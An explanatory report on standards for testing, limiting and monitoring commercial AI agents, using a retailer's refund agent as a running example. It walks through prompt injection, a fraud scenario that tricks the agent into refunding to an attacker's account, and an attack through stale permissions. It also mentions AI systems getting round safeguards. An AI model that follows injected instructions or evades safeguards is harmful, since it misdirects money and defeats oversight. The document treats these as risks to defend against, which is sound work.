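# Safety standards for testing, deploying and monitoring commercial AI agents

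## Commercial AI agents and the kinds of standard that apply to them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions toward a goal someone has given it. Companies now use agents to write code, answer customers, move money and handle patients' requests. A fault in a chatbot usually produces a wrong answer, but one in an agent can also lead to a wrong payment or a deleted record. Since the start of 2026, government agencies, an international financial body and private certifiers have published documents on how a company should limit an agent, test it before use and monitor it afterwards. Few of these documents are legally binding, and the consequences of ignoring them vary widely.

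Large companies have adopted agents faster than smaller ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% reported scaling agents (the stage after experiments and pilots) in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

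Those figures are probably too high for business as a whole. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations regularly used AI, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on a nationally representative survey by the US Census Bureau, puts the share of US firms using AI of any kind in a business function at 18% between November 2025 and January 2026. Those firms account for 32% of employment. Most US firms therefore had no agent last winter, although agents were already becoming common at big companies.

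### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

Suppose an online retailer puts AI on its customer-service page, and a customer writes that a blender arrived with a cracked jug. A chatbot can explain the refund policy and link to a form, but an employee has to process the refund. An agent can handle the refund itself. The model reads the complaint and requests the customer's order from the order database. A request from the agent to another program is called a tool call. The database returns the item, the price and the delivery date. The model compares these with the refund rules in its instructions, finds that the claim qualifies, and makes a second tool call to send the order number and refund amount to the payment system. The payment system issues the refund, and the agent tells the customer.

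When the model decides to make a payment, it produces text in an agreed format, and ordinary software reads that text and makes the payment. The retailer can therefore add a check before the payment that does not depend on the model's judgement. The software can refuse the payment or hold it until an employee has reviewed it. A chatbot has no equivalent point for a check because its output goes straight to a reader.

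Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) made the same distinction when it launched the country's agent framework in January. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), agents can update a customer database or make a payment, which brings a risk of unauthorised or mistaken actions.

Official definitions of an AI agent overlap but are not identical. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says there is "no consensus" on what counts as an agent. It instead describes features that agents commonly share, which are that they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a user's goal. The US definition, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), covers systems that interact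 with an environment, receive information and act autonomously towards a specified goal. The refund agent has the features IMDA describes and also meets the US definition.

At the start of the year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had a Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its documents now use "SI" instead of "AI", so an "SI agent" there need not be superintelligent in any ordinary sense.

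Agents also vary widely in what they can do, and IMDA distinguishes between their action-space and their autonomy. An agent's action-space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions for using them. Its autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to reach its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent that can only read orders, but can investigate complaints however it likes, has a small action-space and a lot of autonomy. One that can pay out any sum, but follows a fixed script and waits for an employee to approve each payment, has a large action-space and little autonomy. "Computer use" agents, which operate a screen by clicking and typing as a person would, have the largest action-spaces. They don't need a separate tool for each task, so they can do more or less whatever a person could do at that computer.

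### The agent, the system around it and the companies behind it

An agent does very little on its own. It is deployed as part of an agentic system, which consists of the model, its instructions, tools, data, memory and permissions, any other agents it works with, and the people who oversee it. At the retailer, the system includes the order database, the payment connection, the login the agent uses for each, and the employee who approves unusual refunds.

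IMDA uses "agentic AI system" to mean the software, while *Response to Consultation*, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sent to a financial standard-setter in July 2026, uses a wider meaning that includes the people. The wider meaning is more useful for preventing bad refunds. If two retailers use the same model, one might let its agent read orders and draft refunds for an employee to send, while the other gives its agent unrestricted access to the payment account. Any test of the model alone will give the same result for both, although the second retailer could lose far more. AIUC therefore argues that assessing the underlying model cannot establish whether a particular deployment is properly controlled. AIUC sells a certification for deployed systems and discloses this commercial interest, but the argument does not depend on AIUC's authority.

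Several companies usually stand behind one agent, and each can test and change different parts of it.

The model developer trains the model and can measure its general behaviour, such as how often it obeys instructions that a stranger has planted in a message. The developer can retrain the model if the results are poor, but has never seen this retailer's refund rules.

The agent vendor, which IMDA calls a system provider, adds instructions, tool connections and safeguards to the model. It can test the product on invented orders and change any of those additions. Unless it is also the model developer, it usually has to use the model as supplied.

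The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, whether or not it built the agent. Here it is the retailer. The retailer holds the real orders and the real payment account, so it is best placed to test the agent against them. It also sets the agent's permissions and decides when an employee must approve an action. It generally can't retrain the model, and it may not be able to see much of what happens inside the vendor's product. To make the agent's activity easier to see, IMDA suggests asking vendors for features such as a separate identity for each agent and a log of its tool calls. If the vendor can't supply them, the deployer should consider another product or a narrower task.

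(The full chain can be longer, with separate companies supplying the platform and the tools, or shorter, when one company does everything.)

Under Singapore's framework, deployers remain accountable for what their agents do, so the retailer answers for refunds that depend partly on a model it cannot alter. IMDA advises deployers to agree in a contract beforehand what they and the vendor must each do on security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. In the United States, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November on a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying.

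### Kinds of standard, and what happens to a company that ignores them

People use the word "standard" for documents with very different force. Binding law has the most, because a legislature passes it and regulators or courts can penalize violations. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for the most serious breaches. Much of the law that matters to an agent that handles refunds is older and doesn't mention AI. If consumer law entitles a customer to a refund for a broken blender, the retailer owes it regardless of what its agent decided.

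Supervisory guidance comes from authorities that oversee licensed firms, such as banks. A bank that disregards it may not have broken any statute, but its supervisor can criticise its controls and press it to fix them. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from many countries, has no direct power over any bank. The FSB (2026) presented its June draft on AI as "a menu of 12 sound practices" that institutions could apply. According to the law firm Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the draft creates no new international standards but is likely to influence supervisors. The final guidance followed on 15 October, after a series of incidents had raised policymakers' concerns about AI systems getting round safeguards. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for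 more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, the FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents and told firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. Supervisory guidance does not apply to an online retailer unless it also runs a financial business, but it does apply to the bank that handles the retailer's payments.

Voluntary government frameworks carry no penalty of their own. Compliance with Singapore's framework is optional, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' behaviour whether or not they comply, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. NIST also takes a voluntary approach. In February it announced a programme of work on agents in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, and the programme's page,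 *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, promises "voluntary guidelines" to inform industry-led standards.

Voluntary guidelines can become close to compulsory in practice, however. The law firm Pillsbury expects NIST's agent standards to influence procurement requirements and the actions of financial supervisors. Once a large customer writes a guideline into its purchasing terms, a vendor has to follow it to win the sale.

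Consensus technical standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where committees of experts draft a text and national members vote on it. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages its AI, is the best-known example in this field. The process often takes years, so standards can lag behind products that change every few months. The standards are voluntary until a law or contract refers to them.

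In a private certification scheme, a company or association writes criteria and a certifier issues a certificate to those who meet them. AIUC-1, published by AIUC, is one such scheme for AI agents. A company that ignores it goes without a certificate, and how much that matters depends on how much its customers value certification.

Industry protocols are technical rules for how programs exchange messages. IMDA names the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to one another, along with newer shopping protocols from OpenAI, Google and Alipay. Unlike the other documents, protocols are enforced automatically, because software that departs from the format fails to connect. But a correctly formatted refund request can still be for the wrong amount. The FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, publishes specifications for how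 people prove their identity to a website. Agents that shop for people raise a similar problem, because the shop needs to confirm that a real customer approved the purchase.

Several of these kinds of standard apply in health care. Medical-device law applies to some software but not all, depending on what the software is for. There is also voluntary guidance. For example, in September 2025 the Joint Commission, which inspects and accredits US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies.

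None of the main documents below is itself a law.

| Body | Document | Date | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST (United States) | AI Agent Standards Initiative, a programme of guidelines and research | Launched February 2026 | Voluntary; may enter purchasing terms and supervision |
| IMDA (Singapore) | Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, version 1.5 | May 2026, updated June 2026 | Voluntary; existing law still applies to deployers |
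| FSB (international) | Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of AI | Draft June 2026, final October 2026 | Not binding; national supervisors may draw on it |
| AIUC (private company) | AIUC-1 | Release of July 2026 | Private; matters where customers or contracts call for it |
| FIDO Alliance (industry association) | Specifications for authentication | First published 2014 | Voluntary; products need them to work together |
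| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI (United States) | Guidance on responsible use of AI in health care | September 2025 | Voluntary |

### From a requirement to a certificate

No matter who issues it, a standard that outsiders can check relies on requirements, controls and evidence. A requirement is something a company must achieve. A control is a specific safeguard or procedure for meeting the requirement. Evidence is anything that lets another person see that the control exists and works.

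AIUC gives a hypothetical case close to the retailer's. The risk is that an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The requirement is that the agent use only approved tools and stay within the authority and transaction limits set for its identity and task. The controls include a list of permitted tools, a cap on transactions and, optionally, human approval of sensitive actions. As evidence, the company can provide the settings that enforce the list and the cap, and records of past tool calls. An independent tester then adds evidence by trying to make the agent take unauthorised actions, open restricted data and make decisions outside its job.

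An audit is an independent examination of evidence against a standard's requirements. Certification is a statement by an outside body that a system or organisation meets written criteria. Accreditation is a judgement that an auditor, tester or certifier is competent to do that work, though hospitals use the word for approval of the hospital itself. Under AIUC-1, accredited outside auditors assess the controls, while AIUC runs recurring technical tests, reviews the results and issues the certificate.

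A certificate covers less than buyers may suppose. AIUC itself distinguishes certification, which ordinarily indicates that something meets specified criteria, from assurance about a deployment, which concerns whether the controls for one defined use are well designed and working. For example, a vendor might hold an accurate certificate for its refund agent, and a retailer might then connect the agent to a payment account that no auditor examined.

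AIUC ties approval to an operating envelope, which is the set of tasks, data, tools, limits and approval rules within which the deployer has cleared the agent to act. If a retailer later lets its agent issue store credit, or the vendor changes the model, someone has to work out which earlier tests still apply. If the change takes the agent outside its envelope, the retailer must reconsider its decision to deploy before expanding the agent's use. AIUC leaves that decision to the deployer, not the assessor or the vendor.

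## How agent standards differ from general AI standards

Before the retailer launches its refund agent, it will probably come across several standards that aren't specific to agents. The vendor may offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report, and the retailer's lawyers may ask about the EU AI Act. These are useful, but they mostly cover a company's procedures or the purpose of its AI, so they provide little evidence about whether a particular agent can send money to the wrong account.

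### What the general standards require

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation decides how to use AI and checks its own work. The organisation must write an AI policy, assess the risks of its AI systems and their likely effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation can omit any of them if it justifies doing so. An accredited certification body then interviews staff, samples records and decides whether to issue a certificate.

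That certificate is evidence that the company has a working method for dealing with AI risk. It doesn't mean that an auditor tried to trick the refund agent, or even watched it issue a refund. The security executive Lenny Zeltser likewise says in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that ISO/IEC 42001 targets the management system, not the agent's behaviour.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, gives free advice on similar topics. Its four parts are govern, map, measure and manage. For the refund agent, "govern" would include naming the person responsible for it, and "map" would include identifying whom a mistaken refund could hurt. The retailer would then measure how often the agent gets refunds wrong and manage the problem, perhaps by lowering the refund limit. Nobody certifies companies against the framework, so a vendor that claims to follow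 it is relying on its own assessment. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment. It keeps the four parts but replaces "AI" with "SI" in the title.

SOC 2 is for companies that provide services to other companies, such as data hosting or payroll software. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) governs it, and an accountancy firm examines the company. The examination always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", meaning that the system processes data completely, accurately and with proper authorisation. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

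The retailer could learn from a SOC 2 report whether the agent vendor cancels departing employees' logins and reviews changes to its code. Even if the vendor opts to include processing integrity, the report would probably not cover mistaken refunds, because they come from the retailer's payment account, which is likely outside the system the vendor's auditor examined. According to Zeltser, SOC 2 also doesn't cover risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection (text planted in material the agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions).

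The AI Controls Matrix comes closest to an agent standard. It is a catalogue of controls for AI services from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. One control requires "security boundaries for agents", and the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) explains how to check it. The auditor requests a list of each agent's role, the programs it can call and the actions it may take, then checks that software enforces those limits and looks through the logs for unapproved tool calls. The auditor also considers whether a person has to confirm actions in sensitive areas. Separate controls cover isolating the agent's tools from critical systems and helping the model tell instructions from data.

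The boundary control sets no numerical limits, however. The retailer still has to decide how large a refund the agent may issue, and an auditor has no maximum failure rate to judge the agent against.

### How the EU AI Act treats agents

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its definition of an AI system includes software that works with some autonomy and produces decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments, so the Act covers the refund agent.

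The Act's heaviest duties depend mainly on what a system is for, and much less on what it can do. The Act lists screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk uses. A refund agent generally falls outside that list, even if it has access to the retailer's entire payment account. This approach fits the Act's main concerns, which are safety and fundamental rights, better than it fits concerns about unauthorised payments.

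The "provider" is the company that develops a high-risk system and puts its name on it. It must manage the system's risks, make logging and human oversight possible, and meet requirements on accuracy and cybersecurity. It must also complete a conformity assessment before sale, and it can do this itself for most of the listed uses. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

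Deployers can also become providers by accident. If the retailer starts using its customer-service agent to rank job applicants, it gives the agent a high-risk purpose and takes on the provider's duties. The risk is greater with agents than with older software, because a few new instructions and a connection to another database may be enough to change an agent's purpose.

The Act's bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Since August 2026, companies have had to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are AI, unless this is obvious. The 2024 text set August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI built into regulated products, but a postponement that EU negotiators provisionally agreed in May 2026 would move those dates to December 2027 and August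 2028. If the retailer sells to customers in the EU, its refund agent needs a clear notice now, and the high-risk dates matter only if the agent's job changes.

### The standards compared

The table compares these documents with AIUC-1, the private certification for agents.

| Standard | Subject of assessment | Result | Agents' actions and permissions | Repeat assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's AI management system | Certificate | Left to the company's own risk assessment | Yearly audits, with full renewal every three years |
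| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Whatever the company chooses to assess | None | Left to the company | No fixed schedule |
| SOC 2 | A service company's controls | Auditor's report | General access controls; agents only if in scope | Usually yearly |
| AI Controls Matrix | Controls around an AI service | Self-assessment or audit findings | Boundaries on each agent's actions and tools | At least yearly, and after significant changes |
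| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An AI system and its intended purpose | Declaration of conformity | Logging, human oversight and cybersecurity | After a substantial modification |
| AIUC-1 | A vendor's agent | Certificate | Tests for unauthorised actions | Quarterly tests and a yearly audit |

None of the general documents focuses on an agent as a particular retailer has configured it. A vendor's AIUC-1 certificate may not cover that configuration either.

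General AI standards were developed for systems that mainly produced an answer, a score or a picture, so they focus heavily on accuracy and bias in outputs. An agent's output can be accurate even when its action is wrong. For example, "Your refund of $60 is on its way" may be a true statement about a payment that should have gone to someone else. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a review for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that the Boston Consulting Group made a similar point in comments to NIST. The group saw the main security question for agents as what a system has permission to do, whereas for models it had been what they could generate.

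Security audits such as SOC 2 have long checked who can log in to which systems. But a retailer's agent may work through an employee's login. If the agent then issues a refund, the records will show that the employee issued it. Agent standards usually call for each agent to have its own identity, so that the retailer can see what the agent did and cut off its access without locking out the employee.

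Test frequency matters more for agents because vendors update them so often. Suppose an agent issues 400 refunds a week, and the day after a yearly assessment a model update makes it misread the refund rules. Unless something else catches the fault, the agent will issue 52 × 400 = 20,800 refunds before the next assessment. Quarterly tests would reduce that to 13 × 400 = 5,200, which is still a lot, so retesting after every important change is a better safeguard.

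The standards differ on which changes require a new assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to repeat its own risk assessment when significant changes occur. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that such changes lead to a new or updated independent assessment. The EU AI Act calls for a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. "Significant" is open to judgement, so a company that wants to avoid an audit can decide that a model update was minor. A written operating envelope that names the agent's model version and tools makes this harder, because anyone can see when one of them has changed.

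### How a certified retailer can pay the wrong person

Suppose the retailer holds a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its AI policy names a manager responsible for the refund agent. Its risk assessment lists incorrect refunds as a risk, so an employee must approve every refund above $100. The auditor reads the assessment and the rule, sees records of employees approving large refunds, and finds everything in order.

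The agent's payment tool accepts an order number, an amount and a destination account. The retailer included the destination because customers' cards sometimes expire before a refund. A fraudster finds a real order number on a discarded packing slip and writes to the agent, claiming that a $60 blender is broken and the original card is no longer valid, and gives a new account number. The agent looks up the order, confirms that the item and amount qualify, and sends $60 to the fraudster. No employee sees the refund because it is below $100.

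The retailer has complied with ISO/IEC 42001, which lets companies choose controls that suit their risks. It limited the amount of a refund but forgot to control who receives it. A good auditor might have asked about destination accounts, but the standard doesn't require auditors to try the trick on the agent. The certificate still has some value, because when the real customer complains, the retailer has to investigate, correct the fault and consider whether it exists elsewhere, although the money has gone by then.

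Someone applying an agent standard to a retailer's refund agent would begin with the payment tool. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task needs, and this agent doesn't need to choose where a refund goes. The retailer can remove the destination field so that the payment system always refunds the original card, and have an employee handle refunds to expired cards. Preventing misdirected refunds then depends much less on whether the model can detect lies. A tester can check the change by sending the agent a few hundred messages with false account numbers and counting the payments that get through.

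### Which documents the retailer needs

The retailer should start with the law, because it isn't optional. For a refund agent, this mostly means consumer law, data protection law and, for customers in the EU, the duty to tell them they are dealing with AI.

It should also ask the vendor for a SOC 2 Type 2 report, since the vendor will probably handle customers' names and orders. The system description near the front of the report is the part to read first. If it doesn't mention the agent product, the report may cover something else the vendor sells.

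ISO/IEC 42001 makes most sense for a company that runs many AI systems or has customers who insist on a certificate. A retailer with a single agent can use NIST's free framework to address many of the same questions. Neither specifies what the agent's payment tool should accept. For that, the retailer can use the agent control in the AI Controls Matrix or Singapore's agent framework, and then test its own configuration. If the vendor holds an AIUC-1 certificate, some of the testing may already be done, although Zeltser advises buyers to check which tools and model versions it covered. Zeltser also suggests looking for ISO/IEC 42001 alongside AIUC-1, so that the buyer has evidence about both the agent and how the vendor manages AI.

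If the budget covers only one piece of work, it is probably best spent on testing the retailer's own configuration, because every other document on the list describes somebody's general practice.

### Do agents need standards of their own?

Many companies think AI agents don't need a new framework. In January 2026, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked for public comment on how to make agents secure. More than 930 organisations and individuals replied, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Wallsten and Oh Lam counted more than 80 substantive comments, and the most common position in them was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations took this view.

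Opponents of separate agent standards have a good case. A refund limit works much the same way whether a clerk or an agent issues the refund, and companies have been restricting logins, keeping logs and reviewing software changes for decades. A second set of standards would make companies prove many of the same things twice, and the cost would fall hardest on small vendors. TechNet, a technology trade group, also warned NIST that premature rules "could freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knows which ones work best.

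Respondents also identified places where the existing rules don't fit agents. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that current definitions of a security incident don't fit well when an authorised agent causes harm. Those definitions suit break-ins, where somebody gets access they shouldn't have. If the refund agent pays a fraudster through its own valid login to the payment system, the retailer's security team may see nothing unusual. Respondents also considered NIST's digital identity guidelines a sound basis but incomplete for agents. BSA, a software trade association, added that agents switch between tools in ways that make fixed access policies hard to enforce.

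So the two sides are closer than they first appear. NIST's summary of the replies, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin et al., 2026), reports wide agreement that agents pose new security threats and that established security practices need adapting to deal with them. Most of the companies that oppose a separate framework still want new requirements for agents, but would like NIST to publish them in documents that their compliance teams already use.

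The Cloud Security Alliance added a control for agents to a general catalogue, which shows that general standards can be extended to cover them. Its guidelines also reduce duplication by letting auditors start with a company's existing SOC 2 or ISO reports and check whether these covered AI-specific risks.

NIST has been slow to extend its older documents to agents. The agency maintains SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use, and is preparing "overlays" that adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists planned overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. The concept paper came out in August 2025, but by late October 2026 only the overlay for predictive AI, the sort of system that scores transactions for fraud, had even an outline to download. NIST was also still considering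 how to fit agents into its draft Cyber AI Profile, which applies its cybersecurity framework to AI. One option in a NIST discussion essay (2026) was a separate section on agents, covering problems such as insecure tool access and misuse of privileges.

Extending an existing framework can also affect competition. Several filers want NIST to adopt their own approach to agent identity, and Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever design NIST chooses could become the default that every other firm must accommodate. They expect insurers, and courts in negligence cases, to treat a published NIST standard as a benchmark even if it is officially voluntary.

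On balance, the critics are right that a separate agent standard would mostly repeat existing work on policies, staff training and ordinary security. Their argument is much weaker for tests of a configured agent. Of the general standards compared here, only the AI Controls Matrix has a control specifically for agents' boundaries, and it leaves the company to decide what those boundaries are.

### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

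The United States has put most of its government work on agent standards under one programme, the AI Agent Standards Initiative. CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, launched it on 17 February 2026. In the announcement, NIST gave a commercial reason for the programme, saying that adoption will suffer if companies can't rely on agents or can't get them to work with one another's systems. NIST also wrote of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", which helps to explain why the programme relies on industry to write the standards.

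NIST describes three pillars of work on the programme's page. Under the industry standards pillar, NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and produces voluntary guidelines. Under the protocols pillar, it tries to remove obstacles to agents from different companies working together, while the National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source software. The research pillar covers ways to identify agents and confirm what they are allowed to do, and better security tests.

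The request for information was already open when the initiative began. It covered threats to agents, how to secure and assess them, and how to limit and monitor the environments where they run. Comments closed on 9 March, and Riggs and colleagues published a summary of the responses in May. Commenters agreed that the threats were new and said that security worries were holding back adoption. They wanted the government to provide practical guidance, promote standards and help companies share information.

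CAISI also planned a series of online listening sessions in April for people in health care, financial services and education (NIST, *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption*). In May, CAISI's head of applied systems, Stevie Bergman, said that organisations adopting AI needed help to evaluate systems and work out which suited their purposes (GovCIO Media, *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, 2026). Such help would be useful to the retailer, which has to choose between agents that it didn't build. The sessions have yet to produce much that a deployer can use, and NIST's list of AI news since the launch includes no report of their findings.

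NIST has published many other documents since February, including finished reports on the statistics of testing language models and on monitoring AI after deployment. In October, NIST's CAISI and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies note that they may also apply to deployers. In November, NIST reported that participants at one of its workshops on incidents had identified older guidance that needs work, including SP 800-61, its guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents.

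Other documents are still drafts. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems and ways to reduce their effects, with comments open until 18 December. The taxonomy is meant to give future standards a common vocabulary. Work on agent identity has so far produced a concept paper and a series of blog posts, the second of which is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

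A company deploying an agent this winter can learn a lot from these publications, but they don't provide a finished set of controls that an auditor could check the agent against. Ten months is a short time in standard-setting, and NIST may well produce such a set. For now, a deployer that wants specific requirements has to look to Singapore's framework, the Cloud Security Alliance or a private scheme such as AIUC-1.

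CAISI became CAISSI after an executive order of 29 September, in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the order changes the government's terminology but not which technologies federal law covers. Existing regulations and contracts keep their wording. But the order starts work on a new legal definition of super intelligence, so the scope could change if Congress amends the law.

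The centre's stated role hardly changed when it was renamed. Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* page, which predates the renaming, describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and research on commercial AI systems. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page uses the same sentence with "SI" in place of "AI". Under either name, the centre helps industry develop voluntary standards and tests models for national security risks, but its listed tasks do not include certifying refund agents.

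The new vocabulary still complicates writing contracts. ISO and the EU continue to use "AI", and Giella (2026) reported in December, in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, that the change is incomplete even within the US government. A retailer that wants its vendor to follow a NIST document should cite the number and version, since the title may change.

### International and European standards

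The international committee for AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, has published several standards for AI in general, including ISO/IEC 42001. Its terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, has defined an AI agent since 2022 as any automated entity that responds to its surroundings and acts to achieve its goals. This definition includes programs far simpler than the refund agent. In 2025 the committee added ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing how an AI system affects people, and ISO/IEC 42006, on the competence of bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001.

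A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing standards to support the EU AI Act. These could eventually matter more to companies than ISO/IEC 42001. Once the European Commission cites one of them in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, which is not true of ISO/IEC 42001. The committee released its draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, for public comment in October 2025. Delays to this work were one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems.

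The telecommunications standards body ETSI published EN 304 223 in early 2026. The standard sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems from design to retirement. It applies to AI in general, so a company deploying an agent would still have to work out what the requirements mean for each tool the agent can use.

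## Setting an agent's permissions and limits

Before the retailer tests its refund agent, it must decide which orders the agent can see and how much the agent can pay out without an employee's approval. Singapore's framework for agents has some of the most practical government advice on these decisions. IMDA revised it in May, using feedback from more than 60 companies, and added case studies of firms that already run agents.

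### Singapore's four dimensions

When MDDI launched the framework in January, it had four "dimensions", and the May revision keeps them.

Under "assess and bound the risks upfront", the deployer first decides whether the task suits an agent, then limits which tools and data the agent can use and how freely it can choose its own steps.

"Make humans meaningfully accountable" starts with assigning responsibilities to people inside the company and agreeing on the vendor's share by contract. The deployer also decides when a person must approve an action and keeps checking that the approvers are paying attention.

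"Implement technical controls and processes" covers the agent's whole lifecycle. The deployer builds limits into the software, tests the agent (Singapore has a separate testing kit), releases it gradually and monitors it. The deployer should also carry out a review when the model or a tool changes.

"Enable end-user responsibility" means telling customers that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and how to reach a person. Employees who work alongside agents also need training, and IMDA wants them to keep their manual skills. For example, staff still need to know how to process a refund if the refund agent goes offline.

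### Whether the task suits an agent

IMDA tells deployers to weigh both how likely an agent is to make a mistake and how bad the result would be. Mistakes are worse if the agent handles sensitive data or takes actions that are hard to reverse. Mistakes are more likely if the task is complex or the agent reads material from outside the company. The refund agent has a fairly simple task, but it moves money and reads messages from strangers, any of which could contain a prompt injection.

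Some tasks don't need an agent. If the retailer refunds every claim under $20 without question, a web form can process the claims, and customers can't get around its rules with a persuasive message. An agent is more useful when the decision depends on what the customer writes, such as whether the blender arrived broken or broke after a month of use.

In May, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published stricter guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out a refund agent, because such an agent handles customers' names and money. A cautious retailer could have the agent draft refunds for an employee to send.

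A company can also split a task by risk. Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, did this with its internal IT requests. According to the case study in IMDA's framework, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample of them. For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

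Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate, so the case shows a way to sort tasks without showing how well it works. The agent itself judges each request's urgency and complexity, which is a weakness because it handles access requests alone but must leave permission changes to people, and the two are easy to confuse. The retailer could avoid this by having its order system sort claims by price, with no judgement from the model.

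### Access to data and tools

Suppose the retailer goes ahead, and its first draft of the agent's operating envelope looks like this.

| Setting | First draft |
|---|---|
| Task | Refunds for damaged, late or missing items |
| Data | The whole order database |
| Tools | Order lookup, order editing, refunds to the original card |
| Limits | $200 per refund, 30 refunds an hour |
| Approval | An employee approves anything above $200 |
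| Identity | The agent uses a customer-service employee's login |
| Detection | Staff check the refund log every four hours |

The draft breaks the principle of least privilege, because this agent needs to see only one customer's orders at a time. If the lookup tool returns only the signed-in customer's orders, a fraudster with somebody else's order number gets nothing, and a prompt injection can't make the agent reveal other customers' addresses.

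The agent doesn't need permission to edit orders either. With it, the agent could change a delivery date to make a late claim qualify for a refund. Read-only access to the order database is enough, and it means the agent can make changes only through the refund tool.

IMDA advises deployers to enforce such limits in software wherever possible. A clever message may get the model to ignore an instruction like "never refund more than $200", but it can't change a limit in the payment system. Checks by another model make more sense for problems that are hard to define in rules, such as abusive language.

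Permissions can also go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical company that connects a scheduling program to its customer-support agent and checks the agent's permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over the scheduling program, uses the old permissions to get into customer accounts, and reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. The retailer can make such an attack harder by having the payment system check permission at every tool call and by keeping the refund agent separate from its other agents.

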